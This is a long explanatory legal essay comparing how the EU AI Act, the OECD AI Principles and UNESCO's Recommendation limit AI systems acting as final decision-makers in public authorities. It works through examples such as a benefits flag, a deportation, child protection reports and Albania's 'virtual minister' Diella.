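# Legal limits on AI systems as final decision-makers in public authority: the EU, OECD and UNESCO rules

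## What counts as an AI system taking the final decision?

Legal limits on AI systems as final decision-makers are rules about how far a public authority may leave decisions about a person's rights or benefits to artificial intelligence (AI). European administrations have begun to explore uses of AI including fraud detection, facial recognition, border control, and the preparation and automation of decisions (Mir, 2024, *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*).

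Three international frameworks address this question. The oldest is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the OECD AI Principles. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted it in May 2019 and last revised it in May 2024. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021, and the agency published it the following year. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and EU lawmakers amended it in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

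The EU, OECD and UNESCO rules contain no general ban on AI systems taking the final decision. Whether one of their narrower rules applies often depends on exactly what the system does and what is left to the official.

A final decision here is the act that fixes a person's legal or practical position unless someone later reviews it. It can still be open to appeal. If a claimant's payments stop on Monday, the final decision was made that day, even if a tribunal later restores the money.

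### One flag, four arrangements

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to compare each disability claimant's records with past cases, and the model flags one woman as probably ineligible. The flag is only a prediction, and its effect on her depends on how the agency has connected it to the payment.

The agency may connect the model directly to the payment software, so that a flag stops the payment. The AI system then takes the final decision, because no official sees the claimant's name before her money fails to arrive. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) likewise treat a recommendation that software applies automatically as a decision. Managers bought the model, chose the score at which a flag appears and approved the link to the payment system, but those decisions covered claimants in general, and no person decided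 her case.

An agency may also stop a payment that an AI system has flagged unless an official objects within ten days. If the official receives 400 flags a week and has time to review only 40, the official decides those 40 cases. In the other 360, the payment stops when the ten days run out, just as it would if nobody had the power to object. Who decides therefore varies from case to case, and the agency's organisation chart will not show which cases an official decided.

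An agency that objects to this may require an official to approve a list of flags before any payment stops. The official then formally makes the decision, but whether they do so in substance depends on what the list contains and how long they spend on it. A list of only names and scores gives them no grounds for disagreement. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions, makes the official's approval even weaker evidence of a human decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address the same difficulty in employment. They interpret the phrase "make decisions" about workers functionally, so that it includes cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. That passage concerns employers, but the reasoning applies fairly easily to a benefits office.

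Finally, the official may open the file, read the medical reports, perhaps write to the claimant, and reach a conclusion that contradicts the flag. This is decision support, because a person takes the decision and the AI output is one input to it. The flag can still harm the claimant. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example, a system that screens applications for benefits such as sickness benefit and passes suspicious ones to a case handler. It classes the system as high-risk, the AI Act's category for uses that are lawful but subject to strict duties, because a flag exposes the claim to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal.

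The agency is responsible for the result in all four arrangements. Under the AI Act it is the deployer, the body that uses an AI system under its own authority, and recital 13 expressly includes public authorities. The company that developed the model and sold it under its own name is the provider, which has its own duties. Under UNESCO's text, people may choose to cede control to an AI system in limited contexts, but the system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability. Moving from a full examination of the file to an automatic stop therefore changes who decides, but the agency remains responsible. The change still disadvantages the claimant. After an automatic stop, no official has examined her file, so a tribunal cannot ask one why the payment stopped, and the agency has to reconstruct its reasons from the model and the data.

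### Four kinds of rule

Legislators can respond to these arrangements with four kinds of rule. The statement that "AI may not decide" could refer to any of them.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some AI practices, including certain forms of social scoring, regardless of how many officials take part. If the agency's model relied on a banned form of social scoring, using it would be unlawful even if an official read the woman's file carefully.

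Some rules allow officials to use an AI tool but forbid them to rely on its output alone. The leading example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made with no meaningful human involvement. This description covers the automatic stop and, on any sensible reading, the 360 files that nobody opened. Lawyers would dispute whether it covers the approval of a list. It does not cover a decision by an official who has really examined the file.

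A duty to provide human oversight concerns whether assigned people can understand, monitor, override and stop a system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight does not by itself require a person to take each decision. An agency could keep stopping payments automatically and appoint a trained team to watch the error rate, reverse bad outcomes and switch the model off when it malfunctions, without anyone on that team reading the woman's file before her payment stopped.

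Under a principle of human responsibility, a person or an organisation, never the machine, is responsible for the outcome. Under the OECD principle of accountability, "AI actors", which include organisations that deploy AI, should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems. An agency can stop payments automatically and still follow this principle, as long as it accepts responsibility for mistakes.

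Only the ban on relying on an output alone distinguishes between the four arrangements. A ban on the practice itself covers all four, while an oversight duty and a responsibility principle are in theory compatible with all four. A government can therefore truthfully say that humans oversee all its systems and remain responsible for all its decisions, even if no human decides any individual case.

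One phrase in the UNESCO text comes close to banning reliance on an output alone. It states that "final human determination should apply" where the effects of a decision would be permanent or hard to reverse, or where someone's life may depend on it. It is arguable whether stopping a disability payment for several months is hard to reverse, because the agency can pay the arrears but cannot undo an eviction. Even if the phrase covers the claimant's case, she still needs to know what legal force it has.

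### What force each text has

An EU regulation is binding law in every member state without needing a national statute, and authorities and courts can enforce it against the benefits agency. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, Smuha contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI regulation around the world.

However, a binding rule may not apply yet. According to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on essential public benefits, apply only from 2 December 2027, so the agency has no Article 14 duty until then.

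Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law that give the legislature's reasons. They create no duties themselves. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, explains that authorities and courts read the articles in light of the recitals. A claimant could not sue the agency for breaching a recital, but a court could use a recital to decide what the article she relies on means.

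The Commission's guidelines rank lower still. The Commission states in them that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It published the guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026 as a consultation draft. Even so, the guidelines are the most detailed evidence of how the Commission understands the law, and it wrote them partly for the national authorities that will enforce it.

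The OECD Council can adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain, but for AI it chose a Recommendation. The OECD describes this as a political commitment and expects adhering countries to do their best to implement it. UNESCO recommends that its member states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other measures that fit their constitutions. The woman whose payment stopped cannot win a case on either text alone, but she may have a better chance if her parliament has turned one of the principles into a statute.

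A rule's strictness is therefore separate from its legal force. The "final human determination" in UNESCO's voluntary Recommendation is a stronger requirement than Article 14 of the AI Act, which is binding law.

### Which software is an AI system

The AI Act applies only if the tool that flagged the woman is an AI system. The EU took its definition from the OECD, as Mir points out, and the two texts are nearly identical. Both describe a machine-based system that serves a stated or unstated objective and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence physical or virtual environments.

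The OECD adds in a separate sentence that systems differ in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. EU lawmakers moved both points into the definition itself. The European Commission reads that definition as requiring some autonomy but not the capacity to keep learning in use, so a model that has not changed since the agency installed it still counts as an AI system. UNESCO declined to fix a single definition, reasoning that it would have to change with the technology. Its Recommendation covers systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour.

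The important word in the EU definition is "infers". Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission describes such software as basic data processing, which follows fixed instructions programmed by people and uses no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its lifecycle.

Suppose the agency replaces its model with a short rule written by a programmer. If a claimant's last medical certificate is more than two years old and no new one arrives within 30 days of a reminder, the software stops the payment and sends a letter of refusal without any official taking part. If the woman's certificate is in the post, or a clerk has filed it under the wrong name, she loses her income just as she would have under the model. Yet the software is very probably not an AI system, and if it isn't,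 the AI Act's bans, high-risk category and oversight duty do not apply. The European Commission accepts in its draft guidelines that not every automated decision-making system falls within the scope of the Act.

Mir gives this as one reason administrative lawyers may at first find the Act disappointing. Its drafters borrowed their approach from product safety law, treating an AI system as a potentially dangerous product, and did not write a code for automated administrative decisions.

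The Act can regulate a tool that advises an official but not a rule-based program that refuses benefits without any official's involvement. A model that only flags files for an official to examine is still high-risk. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect its classification. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as summarising medical reports for a case handler who must still review the relevant information in them, but evaluating the claimant goes well beyond such tasks. The model would remain high-risk even if it only scored claimants and a separate program stopped the payments, because evaluating eligibility is enough to put a system in that category.

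There is a case for the exclusion. When people write the whole rule, they decide in advance what follows from which facts, and a claimant who obtains the rule can read and challenge it. This is harder to do with a score that a model has derived from thousands of old files. But a claimant may be disputing the facts rather than the rule, and software that executes a rule cannot detect that a certificate was misfiled.

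The boundary is also less clear than recital 12 suggests. The definition includes logic- and knowledge-based systems, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge encoded by human specialists. A benefits program that draws inferences from several hundred interlocking rules could therefore be an AI system, even though people wrote every rule. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude some systems that do infer in a narrow way, and they mention linear and logistic regression, two long-established statistical methods, in that context. Logistic regression is a common way to calculate risk scores, so an agency might argue that its flagging tool is not AI. That argument looks weak, because the passage deals with mathematical optimisation and the same guidelines name fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions as examples of AI. Still, the Commission rules out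 automatically classifying any system as inside or outside the definition, so each system needs its own assessment.

A refusal by fixed rules can still fall under EU law. Recital 10 of the AI Act confirms that people keep their existing data protection rights, including those on solely automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR does not depend on whether the software infers anything, so it may cover the agency's short rule about medical certificates even where the AI Act does not apply.

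## What do the OECD AI Principles ask of governments?

The OECD AI Principles apply to the benefits agency both as part of government and as an AI actor. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation should "promote and implement" its five principles, which cover inclusive growth and well-being, the rule of law and human rights, transparency, safety, and accountability. The OECD also calls on every AI actor, including the agency, to apply these principles according to its role. Five further recommendations, on matters such as research funding, data infrastructure and job training, are only for governments.

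None of the OECD AI Principles requires a person to take the final decision. Principle 1.2(b) came closest, and the OECD Council, which is made up of representatives of member governments, reworded it in 2024.

### From "determination" to "oversight"

In 2019 the OECD asked AI actors to adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". In 2024 it changed this wording to "capacity for human agency and oversight" and added that the safeguards should address misuse, deliberate or not, and uses outside a system's intended purpose.

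To determine a matter is to settle it, so "determination" in the 2019 text most naturally meant that a person could settle the claimant's case in place of the machine. "Oversight" is looser, because a monitoring team can provide it without settling a claim. "Agency" keeps part of the older meaning, because it suggests the ability to act and choose. But the OECD does not specify whether it means the official's agency or the claimant's, and "determination" was ambiguous in the same way.

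Even the 2019 wording did not guarantee that a human would have the final say. It called only for a capacity, which an agency could have and never use, and the words "such as" made that capacity one example of a safeguard. An agency that stopped payments automatically in 2020 but let a caseworker reverse the stop on request could have argued that it complied. Still, the revision removed the only phrase in the Principles about a person deciding. UNESCO had adopted the stronger phrase "final human determination" in 2021.

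The loss of "determination" looks more like a side effect of the revision than a decision by governments to give up the idea. The OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which set out the case for the revision, warned that people can use AI systems for tasks beyond their original design, or misuse them by mistake or on purpose. It proposed "human agency and oversight" as part of the answer. The report gave no reason for dropping "determination", and its summary of the changes to principle 1.2 covered privacy, disinformation and misuse but did not mention the new phrase.

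### Overriding, challenging and tracing

The 2024 revision also added a clause on control to the safety principle. Under 1.4(b), there should be mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD report links this clause to fears that humans will lose control of AI, a main topic at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

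That origin helps explain why the clause is about systems rather than individual decisions. Suppose the model works as its developer intended but wrongly flags one woman with an unusual medical history. She wants someone to override the flag, but the clause is about overriding the model. A generous reading could cover her case, since losing an income is arguably "undue harm". It is also unclear whether a person must do the overriding. The OECD's background note describes the change as allowing override "by human interaction", but the clause lacks those words, so an automatic shut-off might satisfy it.

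Principle 1.3 offers the claimant more. Under the 2019 version, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge its outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The current version divides this into two provisions. AI actors should explain in plain terms the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". They should also give people who are adversely affected the information they need to challenge the output, without that condition. An agency with an opaque model might therefore be excused from explaining the flag simply, but it should still give the claimant the information she needs to contest it.

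Principle 1.3 covers only the information needed to challenge a decision, though it is often called a right to challenge. It does not specify who hears the challenge, how quickly, or whether the payments continue in the meantime. The agency could run her objection through the same model and still claim to have followed the principle.

In 2019, the accountability principle (1.5) was a single sentence. The OECD has since moved traceability and risk management into it from the safety principle because, according to the OECD report, they apply to all the principles and to every phase of a system's life. Traceability means keeping track of datasets, processes and decisions so that the agency can analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. In the claimant's case, the records should show which data the model used, who set the score that triggers a flag and who approved the link to the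 payment software. These records could help a tribunal, particularly if no official ever opened her file.

The report defines accountability as the expectation that organisations will ensure their systems work properly and answer for it. After a bad outcome, this "implies taking action to ensure a better outcome in the future". That would help later claimants, but the definition does not mention a remedy for the claimant already affected.

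### What the Principles leave out

The Recommendation does not list any uses of AI that governments should forbid or any decisions that only a person may take. It also has no rule specific to public authority, so the same sentence on oversight applies to a benefits office, a court and a shopping site that recommends products. The operative text mentions public services once, in a 2024 addition under which governments should promote responsible uses of AI at work that improve those services.

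Principle 1.2(a) tells AI actors to respect the rule of law and human rights. A lawyer could argue that this fills the gap, because a public body must then still give reasons, hear the person concerned and leave each decision to the official named in the statute. The argument is sound, but it depends on national law. Where a statute lets software refuse a claim, the principle's general reference to the rule of law is a weak basis for objecting.

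The omissions fit the purpose of the text. The OECD wanted a standard that governments could implement, that was "flexible enough to stand the test of time" and that preserved economic incentives to innovate. The flexibility comes mainly from the phrase "appropriate to the context", which qualifies the safeguards in 1.2(b), the information in 1.3 and the traceability in 1.5. The override clause has only "as appropriate".

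The phrase can make the duties stricter as well as looser. Monthly spot checks may be enough for a system that sorts incoming post, but far too little for one that ends a disabled person's income. A claimant could argue that the only appropriate safeguard in her context is an official who reads the file. But the agency makes the first judgement about its own context, and the Recommendation does not make anyone responsible for correcting it. Most of these duties must also be "consistent with the state of the art", so an agency need not do what is not yet technically possible, but the standard should rise as methods improve.

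The OECD Principles lack a rule against relying on an AI system's output alone, but a draft resolution does contain one for employment decisions. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) presented the draft to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Assembly debates the OECD's work in an enlarged form that includes parliamentarians from OECD countries outside Europe. Under the draft, which a committee adopted on 8 September 2026, states should ensure that no decision with significant adverse effects on a person's hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal rests solely on an automated system. They should also guarantee "qualified human intervention". For staff management in the public sector, the draft calls for human oversight and "accountability for final decisions". The resolution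 is only a draft, and these passages protect workers, not benefit claimants.

### Who has signed up, and who checks

By December 2023 the Recommendation had 46 adherents: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Its influence extends further through the G20, a group of major economies whose members include China, India and Russia, none of which had adhered. At their Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text adopted a month earlier. Because the G20 principles are based on the 2019 text, the OECD's later changes do not automatically apply to them.

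Review of the Recommendation is slow and collective. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee had to report to the Council within five years of its adoption. The 2024 revision started a new five-year period, so the next report is due by May 2029, with further reports at least every ten years after that. The Recommendation provides no procedure for a claimant to complain that her government has ignored it.

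The 2024 report to the Council concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained "fit for purpose overall". Much of the evidence was a count of policies, based on information that national contact points supply about their own governments. The OECD's database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, about 850 of them from the adherents and the EU, and 41 adherents had a national AI strategy. These counts are good evidence that governments are writing AI policies, but they do not measure how individual cases, such as disability claims, are handled.

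The report found that governments had issued mainly non-binding guidelines on human rights and fairness. It also found some firmer measures, including a compulsory rights assessment for Dutch public authorities that use algorithms. Some adherents complained that the principles were too general to turn easily into practical measures, and several thought that managing AI's risks would also require regulation.

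### What the OECD has found inside governments

The OECD's later report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analysed 200 AI use cases across 11 government functions, according to CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*. It warned that skewed data can lead to harmful decisions and that overreliance on AI can spread errors, according to RegFollower, a regulatory news service. Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025) reports that the study advised governments to begin with uses that promise high benefits at low risk. For the benefits agency, that would suggest starting with a tool that drafts routine letters, well before one that stops payments.

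The OECD chapter *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) gives more detailed figures from a survey of 36 member countries covering 2023 and 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part. Of the 36 governments, 31 used AI in internal processes and 27 used it in public services. Governments mostly used generative AI to help staff draft, search and summarise. The chapter describes this as a cautious approach that puts supporting human work ahead of "fully automated processes or decision making".

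That caution was government practice, and governments could abandon it without breaching any OECD rule. The OECD advises each government to choose controls that fit its operations and to apply them in proportion to the risk, which puts "appropriate to the context" in more practical terms.

Controls were much rarer than AI use. Only 14 of the 36 countries required a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 audited systems afterwards. Twelve had internal review committees, whose value, the OECD notes, depends on whether they can make or enforce decisions or only advise. Six had a public register of the algorithms in use. All 36 governments adhere to a Recommendation under which people should be able to challenge an AI output, yet only eight reported a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about AI. That figure probably understates people's ability to challenge decisions, because they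 can often use an ordinary appeal even where there is no special channel for AI. The low number of audits is a clearer problem, because an agency that never checks its model after installing it is unlikely to notice if it keeps flagging the wrong people.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants the G20 to agree on human control of AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government is putting this agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports.

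Burnham proposed four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in". Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The state-backed AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

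The other G20 members may be hard to persuade. In September 2026 their ministers agreed on the "Carolina principles" for emerging technology, which recommend relying on existing sector rules where appropriate and making new rules only for novel issues, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Britain can reply that its main worry, AI that improves itself without human direction, is clearly novel.

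The plan does not mention automated benefit decisions, which are a much older problem. Its first guardrail is similar to the OECD's override clause, since both concern people's power to step in when a system goes wrong. A benefits office could therefore satisfy this guardrail and still stop payments automatically.

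## Which decisions does the UNESCO Recommendation reserve for people?

Unlike the OECD, UNESCO reserves some decisions for people. Paragraph 26 requires "final human determination" for matters of life and death and for decisions whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse". It does not list these decisions, so a tax office, a school and a border post must each work out whether anyone could reverse a decision before making it.

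The paragraph covers decisions that "are understood to have" a lasting impact but does not specify whose understanding counts, so the authority that wants the system is the first to judge whether the rule applies.

The word "final" is harder to interpret. If the aim is for a person to prevent irreversible harm, that person has to decide before the software's decision takes effect. A government could let software refuse applications and argue that a person still has the last word, because an official or a judge hears any appeal. But many people never appeal, so no human decides their cases, and others may win only after they have been deported. An appeal would be enough only if it were automatic and suspended the decision in the meantime.

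It is unclear how carefully a person must "determine" a case. An official who approves a list of names in four minutes could claim to have determined every case on it. In paragraph 51, UNESCO asks governments, companies and civil society to investigate how AI recommendations affect people's "decision-making autonomy". UNESCO evidently knew about the problem but set no minimum standard.

The UNESCO Recommendation also rejects some uses of AI regardless of how many people are involved. Paragraph 26 states that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, but it defines neither term. Under paragraph 57, public authorities should assess their existing and planned AI systems and prohibit any use that would violate the state's human rights obligations. An authority may be lenient when assessing its own systems, but a court may disagree with its assessment because those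 obligations come mostly from treaties that already bind the state.

### Ceding control, keeping responsibility

The UNESCO Recommendation expressly allows some automated decisions. Under paragraph 36, people may cede control to AI systems "in limited contexts" for reasons of efficacy, but AI "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability".

Under paragraph 35, it should always be possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". Under paragraph 68, ultimate responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons, and states should not give AI systems legal personality. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, as companies and many public bodies do. If an AI system had it, an agency could tell a claimant to sue the system, which might have no assets. The word "human" in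 paragraph 36 is a little misleading, because a legal person can be an agency or a company. UNESCO's text therefore does not guarantee that any individual official will answer for a decision.

Read alone, paragraph 36 seems to let a state automate almost any decision as long as a minister stays responsible. It makes only one exception: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." A government lawyer could argue that the drafters considered which decisions should not be ceded and did not include deportation.

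Paragraph 26 requires a human to make the final determination in decisions that are hard to reverse, as well as in matters of life and death. A minister's responsibility for the system does not meet this requirement, because a minister who has never seen a file has not determined anything in it. The minister can explain to parliament why the government bought a system that issued 20,000 refusals, but probably not why it refused a particular family. Paragraphs 26 and 36 are compatible if paragraph 36 gives a general permission to rely on AI systems and paragraph 26 is the exception.

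The UNESCO Recommendation is stricter about who is responsible for a decision than about who makes it. It uses "should", the normal verb in a voluntary text, for both final human determination and the rule on life-and-death decisions. It uses its firmest words, "must always" and "can never", only for responsibility.

Paragraph 36 is less strict about life-and-death decisions than paragraph 26, because "as a rule" allows exceptions without naming any. The most plausible exceptions are systems that have to act faster than a person can, such as emergency braking on a train. Speed is a weak reason for an exception in administration, where an official usually has hours or days to decide. "In limited contexts" has no threshold either. A city that automates one kind of fine clearly qualifies, but an agency that automates nearly all its decisions would struggle to call that limited.

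### A parking fine, a deportation and a child

Suppose a city's AI system reads number plates, checks them against payment records and sends out €40 fines without any official looking at them. The city can refund a wrong fine, so paragraph 26 does not apply and paragraph 36 permits the arrangement. The driver still has some protection under paragraph 38, which provides that people should know when an AI algorithm has informed or produced a decision. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also have access to the reasons and be able to make submissions to "a designated staff member" who can "review and correct the decision".

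To follow UNESCO's text, the benefits agency would have to give the disabled claimant access to a member of staff with the power to restore her payment. The OECD Principles do not provide for such a person.

If the driver never receives the letter, the city may add charges to the small fine and eventually seize the car he needs for work. Each further step does more lasting damage, so permission to automate the fine does not cover seizing the car.

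Deportation falls under paragraph 26 because its effects can be hard to reverse. A court may later let the person return, but by then they may have lost a job, a home and months with their children. If they face persecution in the country they are sent to, their life may also be at risk. A person therefore has to make the decision before the removal, though software may translate documents or summarise the file. Paragraph 40 adds that people should receive a meaningful explanation with any decision whose effects are not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk.

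A social worker or a judge should decide whether to remove a child from its family, although this case is harder to classify. The law often treats removal as temporary, so a child protection agency might call the decision reversible if a judge can return the child after six weeks. But paragraph 26 concerns the *impact* of a decision, not its legal status. A baby cannot get back six weeks with its parents, and a wrong accusation may stay with the family for years.

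The same reasoning covers a decision to leave the child at home. Suppose a neighbour reports violence, and the agency's software scores the report as low-risk and closes it before anyone reads it. If the report was true, the child may die. Closing the report is therefore a decision with a possibly irreversible impact, even though the agency might regard it as routine administration. A rule that only required a person to approve removals would not cover this decision.

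### How the wording changed

UNESCO appointed 24 independent experts to draft the text. Their first version, UNESCO's May *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), does not require final human determination. After a public consultation drew more than 50,000 comments, the experts added the requirement in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), but only for life-and-death decisions. It was extended to decisions that are hard to reverse after governments became involved.

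| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final human determination | No rule | Life-and-death decisions | Also decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse |
| Giving up control | People "would have to share control" | People "would have to rely" on AI | People "would choose to rely" on AI |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance (paragraph 26) | No rule | No rule | AI should not serve either purpose |
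| Self-assessment by public authorities | Is AI appropriate here? | Would it also breach human rights law? | If it would, prohibit the use |
| Staff member who can correct a decision (paragraph 38) | No rule | No rule | People should be able to make submissions to one |
| Legal personality for AI | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The change from "have to" to "choose to" is small but useful. An agency could blame its workload if it had to rely on AI, but it can be held to account for choosing to.

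UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes how governments negotiated the text. Forty-eight member states sent comments on the September draft. Delegates then spent more than 40 hours over 12 days on over 300 amendments, before a final session in June 2021. Governments might have been expected to weaken limits on their own conduct, but the rapporteur gives no reason for the wider version of paragraph 26. It is therefore hard to tell whether they saw it as a serious constraint or as a harmless addition to a text that would not bind them.

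Delegates weakened other passages. The September draft gave people "the right to be aware" that an algorithm was used in a decision. Some states wanted to include only rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and delegates agreed to drop the word "right", so people now "should be fully informed". Russia proposed adding the phrase "on a voluntary basis", and several delegations accepted it although they thought it was already obvious.

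The text ruled out legal personality for AI systems from the start, and UNESCO's rapporteur records a "strong consensus" for keeping that position. But Japan commented that states should not end the discussion, because there was no international consensus and the question might matter in the future.

### Albania's AI "minister"

Four years later, in September 2025, Albania appeared to do what the consensus had ruled out when its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a "virtual minister" called Diella would join his government. Diella was already the digital assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services platform. It would now oversee public procurement, the state's purchase of goods, services and building work, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*. Tirana Times reported that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from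 corruption" because Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

Diella was never legally a minister. Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, and the German broadcaster DW pointed out that Diella was not in the 16-member cabinet President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September. According to AI World, a presidential decree of 12 September made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. The opposition objected to the decree.

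On paper, the arrangement fits paragraphs 35 and 68 of UNESCO's Recommendation fairly well, because the AI system has no legal personality and a named natural person answers for it. The decree did not transfer power to the system, although the title of minister suggests that it did.

Whether Diella's role fits paragraph 26 depends on what it does with a bid. A contract for office paper is easy to reverse, but a person should make the final choice on a motorway contract because it is much harder to reverse once the builders have started. Rama's general responsibility would not be enough, for the same reason that a minister's responsibility does not justify an automated deportation. The decree makes him answerable for how the system functions, which is not the same as having compared the bids. A self-employed builder who lost a tender would also need an official who could review the award and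 correct it, as paragraph 38 describes.

More than a year later, the system meant to do this work did not exist. Rama gave a speech on 17 November 2026 about a new model of centralised procurement, which Abc News covered in *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike*. The government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, quotes him as saying that Albania was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. Diella is to assemble a virtual file on each company from more than 40 public registers. It is also to have "supervision" of drafting technical specifications, calculating spending limits and evaluating bids. According to the agency, Rama also stressed that decision-making would remain human.

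This reverses the usual arrangement, in which people oversee a machine. If Diella supervises the evaluation and officials sign the award, the officials formally decide. But an official who wants to depart from Diella's assessment may have to explain why to colleagues who have heard that the system cannot be corrupt. That pressure could restrain a dishonest official, but it would also discourage an honest one who has spotted an error. The government has not yet shown how much freedom its officials will have. It still uses the title "virtual minister", as in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, where Diella presents the new model in a video message.

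The actress Anila Bisha, who lent Diella her face and voice, sued the Council of Ministers, Rama and the state agency for the information society in Tirana's administrative court. She argued that her contract covered only the assistant on e-Albania, and asked the court to suspend the "minister" until its final ruling, Tirana Times reported. Prosecutors have also opened a large investigation into the state agency that developed Diella, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, which summarises reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money.

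The investigation exposes the weakness in Rama's promise, though it proves neither guilt nor tampering with Diella. The people who choose the software's data and write its criteria can still take bribes, even if the software cannot. Prosecutors can investigate an agency and its staff, but they cannot question an avatar, which is a practical reason for UNESCO's insistence that responsibility stay with people.

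### How UNESCO follows up

UNESCO cannot order Albania, or any other member state, to put a person in charge of a decision. In paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, it instead committed to developing two tools. A readiness assessment helps a country find out how well its laws, institutions, infrastructure and skills equip it to apply the Recommendation. An ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system, including its effects on human rights and on vulnerable people.

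The impact assessment is the more useful of the two for limiting automated decisions. Even in a country with excellent laws, a child protection office may use software that closes reports no one has read. An assessment of that software should reveal the problem before the office starts to use it, because under paragraph 53 it should predict consequences, establish oversight mechanisms and include external review. It could also provide an outside opinion on whether a decision is hard to reverse, which paragraph 26 lacks. But the public may never see the result. In the September 2020 draft, UNESCO wanted all such assessments by public authorities to be open to the public, but the adopted text adds "where appropriate".

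Russia wanted the two assessment tools to be available only on request, and argued that evaluating states was not UNESCO's job. UNESCO's rapporteur notes that many delegations disagreed and pointed out that paragraph 49 already referred to "interested Member States". A government can therefore decline both assessments. Article VIII of UNESCO's constitution still obliges it to report on what it has done about the organisation's recommendations, but it writes that report itself and could describe its AI strategy at length without mentioning who decides individual cases.

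Closer supervision has to come from within each country. UNESCO suggests that public bodies consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer to oversee assessments and audits. Under paragraph 62, oversight authorities, including data protection authorities, should monitor the social and economic impact of AI that states acquire for sensitive uses such as policing, welfare and the courts. Under paragraph 63, there should also be human oversight when judges use AI. A data protection authority could do more for the child or the deportee than UNESCO can, if national law lets it stop a system as well as monitor it.

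## Which state uses of AI does the EU AI Act ban outright?

UNESCO asks states not to use AI for social scoring but does not define the term. Article 5 of the EU AI Act makes a similar ban legally binding and sets out its elements. It also bans AI systems that predict, from a profile alone, that someone will commit a crime. These two bans come closest to the everyday decisions of public authorities. An official's signature alone does not exempt a system from either ban.

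### How Article 5 works

Article 5 bans practices rather than technologies, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For nearly every listed practice, it forbids placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A company that sells a banned scoring tool to a benefits agency therefore breaks the law before the tool has scored anyone.

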